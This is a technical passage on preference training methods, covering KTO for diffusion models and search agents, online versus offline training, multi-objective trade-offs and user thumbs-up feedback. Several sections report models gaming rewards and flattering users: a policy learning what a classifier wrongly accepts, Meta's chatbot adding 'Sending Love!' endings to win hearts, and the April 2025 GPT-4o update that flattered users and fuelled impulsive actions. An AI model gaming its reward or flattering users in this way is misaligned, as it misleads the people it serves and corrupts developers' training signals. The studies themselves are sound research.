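KTO also works for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in tokens over several passes, in no fixed order. These models have no simple formula for the probability of a whole answer, so the log-ratio has to be estimated. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) replaced each log-probability with an estimate of a lower bound on it, and used the batch average of the resulting log-ratios as KTO's reference point.

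After training, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, gave answers that beat the original model's 65.9% of the time on KTO Mix 14K and 62.3% on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With a second judge, the rates were 63.8% and 62.2%.

LLaDA-1.5, which other researchers had trained on about 350,000 pairs, reached 57.2% and 60.3% on the same tests. Jindal and colleagues warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. They trained their model on data from the same sources as the test prompts, whereas LLaDA-1.5 was trained on a different mixture. The lead on UltraFeedback is also only two points.

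In their runs with unequal numbers of labels, removing good answers hurt much more than removing bad ones, even though they reweighted the two classes to balance them. This qualifies the earlier result on discarding good answers. KTO can work with few good labels, but these are still more useful than bad ones.

### Search agents with labelled trajectories

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest test of labels that describe whole trajectories. It reports on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. A trajectory counted as good if it was complete and the agent used its tools correctly and supported its final answer with the evidence it had found. Bad trajectories included those with wrong or empty answers, timeouts, unsupported conclusions or needless further searching. These labels describe the trajectory itself, although some of the data came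 from deliberate contrasts between stronger and weaker searches.

The agents, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, first learned to imitate successful searches. Chen and colleagues then trained one version of each with KTO on the labelled trajectories and another with DPO on pairs from the same pool. They tested the agents on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

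| Training | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.5% | 65.0% |
| Then DPO | 49.5% | 63.5% |
| Then KTO | 57.0% | 66.5% |

Of KTO and DPO, only KTO improved on imitation at both model sizes. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two methods received the data in different forms. They also note that the results don't establish statistical significance. The larger gap between KTO and DPO is 15 questions, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. At 27 billion parameters, KTO's gain over imitation is three questions.

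The agents also timed out more often after KTO, even though timeouts were among the trajectories labelled bad. The rate rose from 9.5% to 20.0% in the smaller agent and from 15.5% to 26.0% in the larger one. Chen and colleagues link KTO to a tendency for the agent to check its own work. A fixed dataset cannot show that a new habit has gone too far, because nobody judges the searches that the trained agent now carries out.

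### Fresh samples

Online training addresses this problem by having the current policy write new answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*. They ran two rounds of DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. In each round, the pairs contained either fixed answers from the dataset or fresh answers from the model in training. PairRM, a model that ranks answers, judged both kinds. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

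| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed | Fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama did better with fresh answers from the start, and two rounds of them raised its win rate to 44.5%. Zephyr improved more with fixed answers in the first round and with fresh ones in the second. Phi-2, the smallest model, did better with fixed answers throughout, though its scores hardly changed.

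Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. A model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. Coverage is a similar explanation. When a weak model writes both answers in a pair, both are likely to be poor, so comparing them provides little information about what a good answer looks like. For a strong model, the problem is instead the fixed dataset, which may contain few answers as good as the model's own.

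The experiment used pairs, so it is only indirect evidence of how fresh labels would work. Fresh answers also need new judgements, which are easier to get from PairRM than from people.

#### Does online training generalise better?

Karouzos and colleagues argue that offline methods specialise too much in their training material. Their evidence is that win rates on Reddit posts and news articles differed by 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO. But the two methods did almost equally well on news articles, with win rates of 58.1% and 58.8%. The difference is larger for DPO because it did far better than GRPO on Reddit posts. PPO did better on news articles than on Reddit posts, mainly because it lost some of its earlier ability on Reddit posts.

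There is better evidence that online training preserves variety. In one set of runs, the researchers trained on synthetic preferences that always ranked a larger model's summary above the original one. On a measure of how much 16 summaries of the same text differed in meaning, the offline methods scored 0.07 to 0.08, while the online methods PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25. Models trained offline often opened summaries of unrelated articles with the same stock phrase, and the judge did not penalise this repetition.

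#### Online training after KTO

Chen and colleagues continued training the KTO version of their larger search agent online, trying three variants of the GSPO algorithm. The plain variant kept the full search history. The second compressed the history when it became too long, which split one search into several training segments. The third, CM-GSPO, also compressed the history but weighted each segment by its length, so that a search didn't count for more just because it had been split more often.

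| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Seal-0 | Xbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 66.5 | 75.8 | 49.5 | 62.0 |
| Then plain GSPO | 66.0 | 65.7 | 43.2 | 52.0 |
| Then GSPO with compression | 64.0 | 59.9 | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Then CM-GSPO | 75.5 | 72.0 | 62.2 | 70.0 |

Two of the three variants made the agent worse on every benchmark, and the third improved it on three out of four. Each benchmark had only 100 to 289 questions, but drops of 10 and 16 points on BrowseComp-ZH are hard to attribute to chance. Fresh samples therefore do not guarantee an improvement over good offline training. CM-GSPO did reduce timeouts, from 26.0% to 4.5% in the larger agent and from 20.0% to 0.5% in the smaller one.

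### Online learning from a reward of 0 or 1

A good-or-bad label can serve directly as the reward in online training. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to each prompt and gives each one a weight, called its advantage:

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

The group average gives each prompt its own baseline. KTO has no such baseline, and DRO has to learn one with a second network. With one success among eight answers, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The good answer therefore has an advantage of +2.6 and each bad one −0.4, so training pushes hard towards rare successes.

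If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is a problem if a good answer exists but the model almost never writes it. A group of eight contains at least one success 25% of the time when the success rate is 3.5%, but only 4% of the time when it is 0.5%.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, observed this failure in a simple task. They gave a model a reward of 1 for producing a particular film quotation and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no visible progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it.

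These two models also differ in size and generation, so the starting rate may not be the only reason. A cleaner comparison varied the starting rate within a single model. The model learned quickly if it had first received extra training on the quotation, and failed completely if it had first been trained to avoid it. Clay and colleagues found a similar pattern on a single competition mathematics problem.

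Partial credit can solve the problem. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues based the reward on the number of edits needed to turn the model's text into the target. For the mathematics problem, a language model gave credit for five intermediate results. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach behaviour that the model almost never showed before. But they designed each reward for one known answer, and partial credit for helpfulness is much harder to specify.

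Another remedy is to train first on a fixed dataset that contains successes from people or stronger models, then switch to fresh samples once the policy sometimes succeeds by itself. The search agents were trained in this order, which was also the best of the sequences shown above for Zephyr.

#### Checkers and classifiers

The value of fresh samples also depends on what judges them. A program such as a unit test can judge any number of new answers by the same rule. When the labels come from people, developers can train a classifier on the fixed labels and use its predictions as the reward. The policy then writes new answers, but the training uses no new human labels.

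Training on newly sampled answers may bring little improvement by itself. In the mathematics experiment with Q-RM, DPO on fixed pairs did about as well as online algorithms that scored whole answers with a reward model trained on the same pairs.

In the safety experiment, GRPO's results depended heavily on the reward model. With a reward model trained only on the cybercrime comparisons, Llama gave safe answers to 39.5% of prompts about violence after GRPO. With one trained on synthetic preferences about violence, it gave safe answers to 95.6%. The second run also used a different imitation step, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

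A classifier's errors, like any labeller's, do the most harm where good answers are rare. If it accepts 5% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, and only 1% of the policy's answers are good, then 85% of the rewarded answers are actually bad. GRPO gives each of these false successes the same large advantage as a real one. An offline dataset labelled by the same classifier starts with the same error rate, but its errors stay fixed. In online training, the policy can learn which bad answers the classifier accepts and write more of them.

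Test scores can improve even when an online reward is uninformative. Clay and colleagues discuss experiments in which random rewards improved some models' mathematics scores. They attribute this to training on a narrow set of problems that the models already tended to solve, so that random rewards mostly reinforced correct answers. Random rewards made the models worse when training used a broad mixture of prompts. A comparison of online methods on a narrow task therefore needs a control run with random labels.

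## Combining several attributes in one model

With one dataset per attribute, developers can train a helpful model or a harmless one. To train a single model for both, they must first decide how much helpfulness is worth giving up for more harmlessness, because the labels do not show that tradeoff.

### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and a model can give three answers.

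| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: full details, no warnings | 3 | 0 |
| B: the safe limit, warning signs and emergency advice | 2 | 2 |
| C: a refusal | 0 | 3 |

One answer dominates another if it scores at least as well on every attribute and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal, and their scores make up the Pareto front. The same definitions apply to policies if we use average scores.

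The usual way to choose is to weight helpfulness by w and harmlessness by 1 − w. The totals are then 3w for A, 2 for B and 3 − 3w for C. C is best when w is below 1/3, B when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3.

A weighted sum can miss part of the front. If B scored only 1 on each attribute, its total would always be 1, while the better of A and C would always total at least 1.5. No weight would select B, although neither A nor C dominates it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *ParetoHqD*. Their method fine-tunes a model on answers near the front whose scores fit the desired balance.

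The objection is weaker for average scores. A policy that gives A and C equally often averages 1.5 on both attributes, which beats this weaker B. But half its users get a dangerous answer and the other half get a refusal, so the average may be the wrong thing to maximise.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that several slightly good scores can outweigh one critically low score. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) transform the rewards before adding them. In the notation of the noisy-threshold model, they add up log σ(s_k − c_k). If the judges' errors are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that an answer gets a good label on every attribute. With both thresholds at 0, the weaker B gets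 good labels on both attributes 53% of the time, compared with 48% for A and for C, so this rule selects B, the compromise that the weighted sum misses.

### Pooling datasets and weighting losses

The simplest approach is to pool the datasets and train on all the labels with one loss. Each attribute then counts in proportion to its number of labels, so 90,000 harmlessness labels outweigh 10,000 truthfulness labels nine to one. If an answer is good on one attribute and bad on another, its two labels push its probability in opposite directions.

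Such conflicts can be very common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, compared 92,858 pairs of summaries on quality, as judged by humans, and on conciseness, as measured by length. In 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one. Developers could keep only the pairs in which one summary is better on both attributes, but this removes every example of a trade-off.

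Developers can also merge two signals about the same answer into one training weight. *ToolRec* (2026) does this with unpaired labels and KTO in a system that recommends queries. It uses one weight for the user's apparent confidence and another for usefulness to the system. A good example gets the larger of the two weights and a bad example gets the smaller, so a bad example counts heavily only if both weights are large.

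Weighting the losses removes the effect of dataset size. Each attribute has its own loss L_k, averaged over its own dataset, and training minimises

w₁ · L₁ + w₂ · L₂ + … + w_K · L_K.

Weighting each attribute's DPO loss gives a different result from weighting the rewards. Suppose answer A is 4 points more helpful than B but 1 point less harmless. With equal weights, A's combined reward is 1.5 points higher. The weighted DPO loss instead fits the average of two win rates, σ(4) = 98% and σ(−1) = 27%. That average is 63%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.5 points, so weighted DPO understates large advantages.

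An existing method, MODPO, corrects this. It first trains a policy on one attribute, then inserts that policy's implicit reward into the DPO loss for the other (described in Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*). DRO does not need this correction if every answer has a label on every attribute, because its squared error is smallest when the fitted reward equals the weighted average of the labels.

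### One attribute as the goal, the others as constraints

Developers may find it easier to state a minimum standard than a weight. They can then maximise

average of s₁ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average of s_k ≥ b_k for every other attribute k.

The standard solution gives each constraint a multiplier λ_k, which rises while the policy is below b_k and falls while the policy is above b_k. For any fixed multipliers, the policy maximises s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ_K s_K with the usual KL penalty, so the constraints are a way of finding the weights automatically.

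*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* applies this to preference pairs, with win rates in place of scores. Win rates estimated from a finite dataset can be too high, so its method, MOPO, applies the constraints to deliberately low estimates. Because the right minimum win rates are unknown, MOPO also resets each one during training to a fraction of what the policy recently achieved. This makes training practical, but the minimum is no longer a fixed safety standard.

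The table shows normalised rewards for versions of Zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model. The PARM method guides generation with one reward model trained on all the attributes.

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| DPO on pairs where attributes agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
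| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on one attribute severely damaged the others. MOPO beat DPO trained on the agreeing pairs in helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. It was more helpful and funnier than PARM but less harmless.

A constraint on an average still permits some very bad answers. If the painkiller answers must average at least 1 on harmlessness, the most helpful policy (ignoring the KL penalty) gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half. Developers who want to rule out A need a penalty on each unsafe answer, like the one in *BSO*.

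### Conflicting gradients

Even with well-chosen weights, a single training step can improve one attribute and damage another. Let g_k be the gradient of L_k, the loss for attribute k. A small step against a direction d lowers L_k if the dot product g_k · d is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients for two attributes are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). With equal weights, the combined gradient is g₀ = (1.5, 0.5). Its dot product with g₁ is 6 and with g₂ is −1, so a step along g₀ improves the first attribute and worsens the second. The direction (0.94, 1.06) would improve both, with dot products of 3.8 and 0.1.

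Conflict-averse gradient descent finds such directions by searching within a distance c · ‖g₀‖ of the weighted gradient for the one that most improves the attribute that would otherwise do worst. The direction above is the result for c = 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that in language models this correction can shift training too far towards an attribute with a low weight. Their method, RACO, limits each attribute's share of the correction to its chosen weight.

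RACO was tested on answer pairs from BeaverTails, judged on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with four models of 4 billion parameters each. GPT-5.1 compared the resulting answers with those from two earlier methods, including plain loss weighting, and gave priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight tests, with 53 to 77% of the comparisons in each. With equal weights, it won five of the eight, with 47 to 71%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests 166 comparisons per test and a standard error of about 4 points, so the results near 50% could be due to chance.

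Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. RACO therefore changes the path of training rather than defining a new compromise between attributes. The path matters because a large network has many stationary points and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

### Combining policies during generation

All of these methods need a new training run when the weights change. An alternative, which Shi and colleagues call multi-objective decoding, is to train one policy per attribute and combine the policies as they generate text.

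The method follows from the formula for the optimal policy, π_k = π_ref · e^(s_k/β) / Z_k, if every policy has the same reference model and the same β. Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply:

π₁^(w₁) · … · π_K^(w_K) = π_ref^(w₁ + … + w_K) · e^((w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K)/β) / (Z₁^(w₁) · … · Z_K^(w_K)).

If the weights add up to one, the first factor is π_ref. The denominator is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The product is then the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards, w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K. If the weights add up to a different total W, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows that the product also needs the factor π_ref^(1−W).

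With the original scores for the painkiller answers, β = 1 and a reference model that gives all three equally often, the policies are:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Trained for harmlessness | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Product with equal weights | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% |

B is not the most likely answer under either single policy, but it is under their product.

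If the helpfulness policy had β = 0.5 and the harmlessness policy had β = 1, equal weights would count helpfulness twice as much as harmlessness. Each policy also has to be close to its optimum. This requirement suits DRO better than KTO because KTO has no target log-ratio.

#### The token-by-token approximation

The product is exact for whole answers, but normalising it would require summing over every possible answer. In practice, developers multiply the policies' probabilities for the next token, rescale the products to sum to one, choose a token and repeat. The rescaling factor depends on the text so far, so the result generally differs from the exact product.

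Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) give an example in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*. Two policies both start an answer with token 0 with probability 3/8 and with token 1 with probability 5/8. After token 0, they agree on the continuation. After token 1, each gives 90% probability to a different continuation, so the equally weighted product of their probabilities adds up to only 2 · √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.6. In the exact product, the two openings have equal weights, 3/8 · 1 and 5/8 · 0.6, so each should occur half the time. The token-by-token rule still chooses token 1 with probability 5/8, because the later disagreement doesn't affect its choice.

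They analyse a correction that works as follows:

1. Generate several complete answers with the token-by-token rule. For each one, record ρ, the product of the sums before rescaling. It is lower when the policies disagree more.
2. Start with the first answer.
3. Consider the others in turn, and switch to a new answer with probability ρ_new / ρ_current, or always if this ratio is above one.

In the example, one such step lowers the share of answers that start with token 1 from 62.5% to 53.1%. But if an answer repeated this example many times, the number of candidates needed would grow exponentially with the answer's length.

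Kurennoy and colleagues combined two DPO-trained versions of a small Gemma 4 model, one trained for accuracy and one for brevity. On GSM8K, using three candidates per problem raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens, but it also increased response time by 16 to 20% in a small test. In a second experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, correcting with 17 candidates made answers slightly more harmless and less helpful, and lowered the weighted score at two of the three weightings. Sampling more accurately from the product of the two policies doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the product also reflects the KL penalty and any flaws in those policies.

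#### Comparing the product with a trained policy

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tested, mostly on Qwen3-0.6B, whether a token-by-token product matches a policy trained directly on the combined reward. For combinations of correctness and brevity in mathematics, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single policy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

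The results were worse for policies trained offline, the setting that matters most here. Hamidieh and colleagues trained policies on 20 simple text properties, such as formality and readability, and built 32 combined rewards from them. In all 32 cases, the product of policies trained online by GRPO was closer than the reference model to a policy trained directly on the combined reward. The product of policies trained offline by DPO was closer in only 13 cases, although it recovered most of the gain in reward. A product of offline policies can therefore score well but behave quite differently from the directly trained policy.

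Running several models at once also takes more memory and computation. Averaging the models' parameters takes less of both, but Shi and colleagues found that combining the models' probabilities instead gave a 12.8% higher overall reward with three equally weighted attributes.

Two other methods leave the main model unchanged. For each attribute, Fu and colleagues write one prompt that encourages it and another that discourages it, then raise the probability of tokens that are more likely under the first. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, use one token-level reward model per attribute and treat the attributes as competing players in a game, because they consider a fixed weighted sum too crude. Yet they prove that the outcome maximises a weighted sum, with weights set by the user, minus a KL penalty and a further penalty for making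 any candidate much less likely.

### Which methods can use labels alone

Most of these experiments used pairs or numerical scores, but several of the methods would also work with labels.

| Method | Data in the experiments | Labels alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted losses | Pairs judged on every attribute | Yes, with a single-label loss for each attribute |
| MOPO | Pairs judged on every attribute | Not as designed, though a minimum share of good labels could replace the minimum win rate |
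| RACO | Pairs judged on every attribute | In principle, since it only needs one gradient per attribute |
| ParetoHqD | Scores on every attribute | Only crudely, by keeping answers that are good on all attributes |
| Product of policies | Policies trained with PPO, GRPO or DPO | Yes, if each policy comes close to its KL-penalised optimum |

### Thresholds that are not comparable

A good label on harmlessness and a good label on helpfulness do not represent equal amounts of quality. Under the noisy-threshold model, each attribute's scale has its zero at the judge's threshold, and the scale's unit depends on how noisy the judge is.

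In a weighted sum of scores, the unit of each score matters but the zero point doesn't, because adding a constant to every answer's harmlessness only changes V(x). If the harmlessness judge becomes twice as consistent, all differences in harmlessness double. The original answers B and C then have harmlessness scores of 4 and 6, and with equal weights they tie at 3, whereas before B scored 2 and C scored 1.5.

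The threshold does matter when the reward is 0 or 1, or when developers maximise the probability that an answer is good on every attribute. The weaker B from the earlier example scores 1 on each attribute. If the judge becomes stricter about harmlessness, raising that threshold from 0 to 2, and nothing else changes, the refusal C becomes the best answer, with a 37% probability of two good labels, compared with 20% for B and 11% for A.

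Choosing weights automatically can hide this problem. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose weights for each prompt. They compute its target weights from the attribute scores of answers that people preferred overall. Each attribute's weight is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%. Adding one point to every score on the second attribute would make these weights equal without changing which answers are better.

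Some training methods discard the scale as well. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation and that DPO uses only the winner of each pair. A reward with tiny differences between answers can therefore change a policy as much as one with large differences. (A noisy judge preserves some information about scale, since close pairs will sometimes go the other way.)

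More labels on the separate attributes cannot solve this, because none of them compares a gain in harmlessness with a loss of helpfulness. Developers need some judgements of overall quality. Hamidieh and colleagues' regression method could use these. It takes several answers to each prompt, scores them on the overall goal and finds the weights α_k for which

overall score ≈ β · (α₁ · log-ratio₁ + … + α_K · log-ratio_K),

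after subtracting each prompt's average from both sides. The fitted weights absorb differences in scale between the policies. On the 32 combined rewards, products with fitted weights missed the trained policy's gain in reward by a median of 28% for GRPO and 19% for DPO. With the true weights, the errors were 19% and 21%.

### Answers labelled on only one attribute

When each attribute is labeled in a separate dataset, an answer with a harmlessness label usually has no truthfulness label. Most researchers avoid this situation. Liu and colleagues, for example, define their dataset so that every pair of answers has a preference on every attribute.

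Treating missing labels as good or bad would reward bad answers or penalise good ones. Weighted losses avoid this because each attribute's loss uses only that attribute's dataset. But the effective weight of each attribute then varies from prompt to prompt. If all the harmlessness labels concern dangerous requests and all the helpfulness labels concern ordinary ones, harmlessness has the full weight on dangerous requests. For those requests, nothing in the data favours a safe, useful answer over a flat refusal, whatever weights the developers chose.

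Separate datasets also leave the overlap between attributes unknown. If 80% of answers are harmless and 70% are truthful, the share that are both could be from 50% to 70%. Developers can train a classifier on each dataset and use it to fill in the missing labels, but a classifier trained on dangerous requests may be unreliable on history questions. They could measure both the overlap and the classifiers' errors by having people judge a few hundred randomly chosen answers on every attribute.

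Combining policies during generation avoids the problem of missing labels, since each policy needs only its own dataset. But each policy also affects answers to prompts unlike any in its data. A harmlessness policy trained only on dangerous requests should ideally have log-ratios near zero on a history question, but nothing in its training ensures this. Kurennoy and colleagues trained their helpfulness and harmlessness policies on the same conversations, so they did not test this case. Hamidieh and colleagues also kept the training prompts fixed, and state that they have not tested whether policies trained on different sets of prompts can be combined to predict the result of training on new ones.

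## When users supply the labels

Chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers, and users click them for free. Each click labels an answer good or bad, which is the kind of data KTO was designed for. But the buttons don't specify which attribute of the answer to judge, and users choose which answers to label.

### Who clicks

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 563,612 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The interactions date from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each full month. Users gave a thumbs up to 75.7% of the sampled interactions in October 2024, 72.8% in December 2024 and 83.7% in October 2025.

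Everyone in this sample chose to click, and Sharma and colleagues warn that people may do so mainly when an answer is notably helpful or notably bad. Suppose satisfied users click with probability a and dissatisfied users with probability b. Under the noisy-threshold model, the probability that a click is a thumbs up is then

σ( s − c + log(a/b) ).

Differences in which users choose to rate therefore have the same effect as a stricter or more lenient judge. A 75.7% approval rate among raters means that 90% of all users were satisfied if dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, but only 51% if satisfied users are three times as likely to rate.

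A constant shift does little harm because training methods can absorb it, but when a/b differs between kinds of answers, training treats users' greater readiness to click as higher quality. Thumbs data rarely contain two rated answers to the same prompt, so developers can't cancel differences between users by forming discordant pairs.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the hearts that users can attach to messages in Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add one as a friendly way to end a conversation. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, so most of their "bad" labels came from people who didn't react.

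The rise in Claude's approval rate is also hard to interpret, because the answers may have improved or the users who click may have changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users complain less about basic failures as models improve, which would change the mix of rated conversations. The share of rated conversations about software development did fall over the period.

### What people mean by a thumbs up

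There is little research on this question. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined how 32 products collect feedback. They found hard-to-find buttons, unclear wording and little attention to what users gain by responding. They also point out that a binary vote doesn't show which aspect of an answer influenced the rater. A thumbs down on a refusal could mean that the user found it unjustified or preachy, or only that they still wanted the answer.

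Han and colleagues checked whether clicks predict whether users return. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down 7% lower. These are correlations, and people who like chatbots may both click more and return more. Even if clicks measure satisfaction, a satisfied user may have received a false answer.

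User feedback can still contain information that model judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied complaints that users wrote in their next message. They had two models revise the criticised answers, with and without seeing the complaint. In real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

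The researchers then took the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to judge which revision was better. This judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, though it could also declare a tie. These figures are uncertain because another model decided whether a problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with human checks on real conversations. They agreed much better on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and in those cases the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

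A written complaint is much more informative than a thumbs down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to identify the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe might then object that it isn't vegan, but that complaint doesn't apply to everyone who asks for one. If that user had clicked thumbs down instead, a good answer to the original question would have received a bad label.

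### How users rated harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues were mainly interested in conversations that could weaken a person's grasp of reality or control over their own decisions. They used a language model to look for cases where the assistant confirmed false beliefs, made moral judgements for the user, or took over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message to a romantic partner. Even the most common severe problem, distortion of reality, occurred in only 0.076% of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025.

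In the thumbs data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs up more often than average. Where the transcript showed signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their own values or accepted moral judgements that were not their own. Users in the latter group often expressed regret, so they knew something had gone wrong, whereas people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory have no such reason to complain.

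The harmful answers may not have caused the high ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who come for reassurance may rate generously whatever answer they get. A prompt-specific baseline could remove generosity that is predictable from the prompt, but a baseline shared by all prompts would reward the harmful answers whether or not they caused the high ratings.

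Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, sampled 32 answers to each and selected those that the preference model scored highest. Users apparently preferred harmful answers, but stronger selection with the preference model neither raised nor lowered the rate of such answers much.

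### Two production systems at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict hearts and used it as a reward. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts.

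In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares their behaviour, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. The tone became noticeably more cheerful. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at both. Optimising too strongly for hearts also taught the model to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which exploit users' habit of clicking at the end of a conversation.

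Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was engagement, which thumb ratings measure more closely than they measure truthfulness or harmlessness. They trained classifiers to predict several user reactions and kept two, one for a thumbs up and one for whether the user replies within ten minutes.

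Neither classifier served as a reward in reinforcement learning. They only helped to rank candidate answers in rejection sampling, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and training imitates the best one if its score is high enough. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons. Nie and colleagues give four reasons for this restriction:

- Users often skip the button after a clarifying question and click after the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions.
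- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can therefore score well by recognising the use, which is the imbalance that BCO's prompt weights are meant to correct.
- The classifier pays too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest answer.

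They also cite the failure of their twelfth version. The reward model scored its answers above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. With real users, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. The version had overfit to a reward model, so its failure is only indirect evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Afterwards they kept such win rates below 65%.

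Rejection sampling limits the damage because one round of imitating the best of k answers can make any answer at most k times as probable. Repeated rounds weaken this limit. Han and colleagues also chose the best of only four answers, but they did so over about 10,000 training steps.

Nie and colleagues released eight versions to the public, seven of which increased engagement, but did not report the effect of the thumbs classifier separately. They leave open how to use such signals in reinforcement learning, detect reward hacking reliably and optimise whole conversations instead of single replies.

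### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

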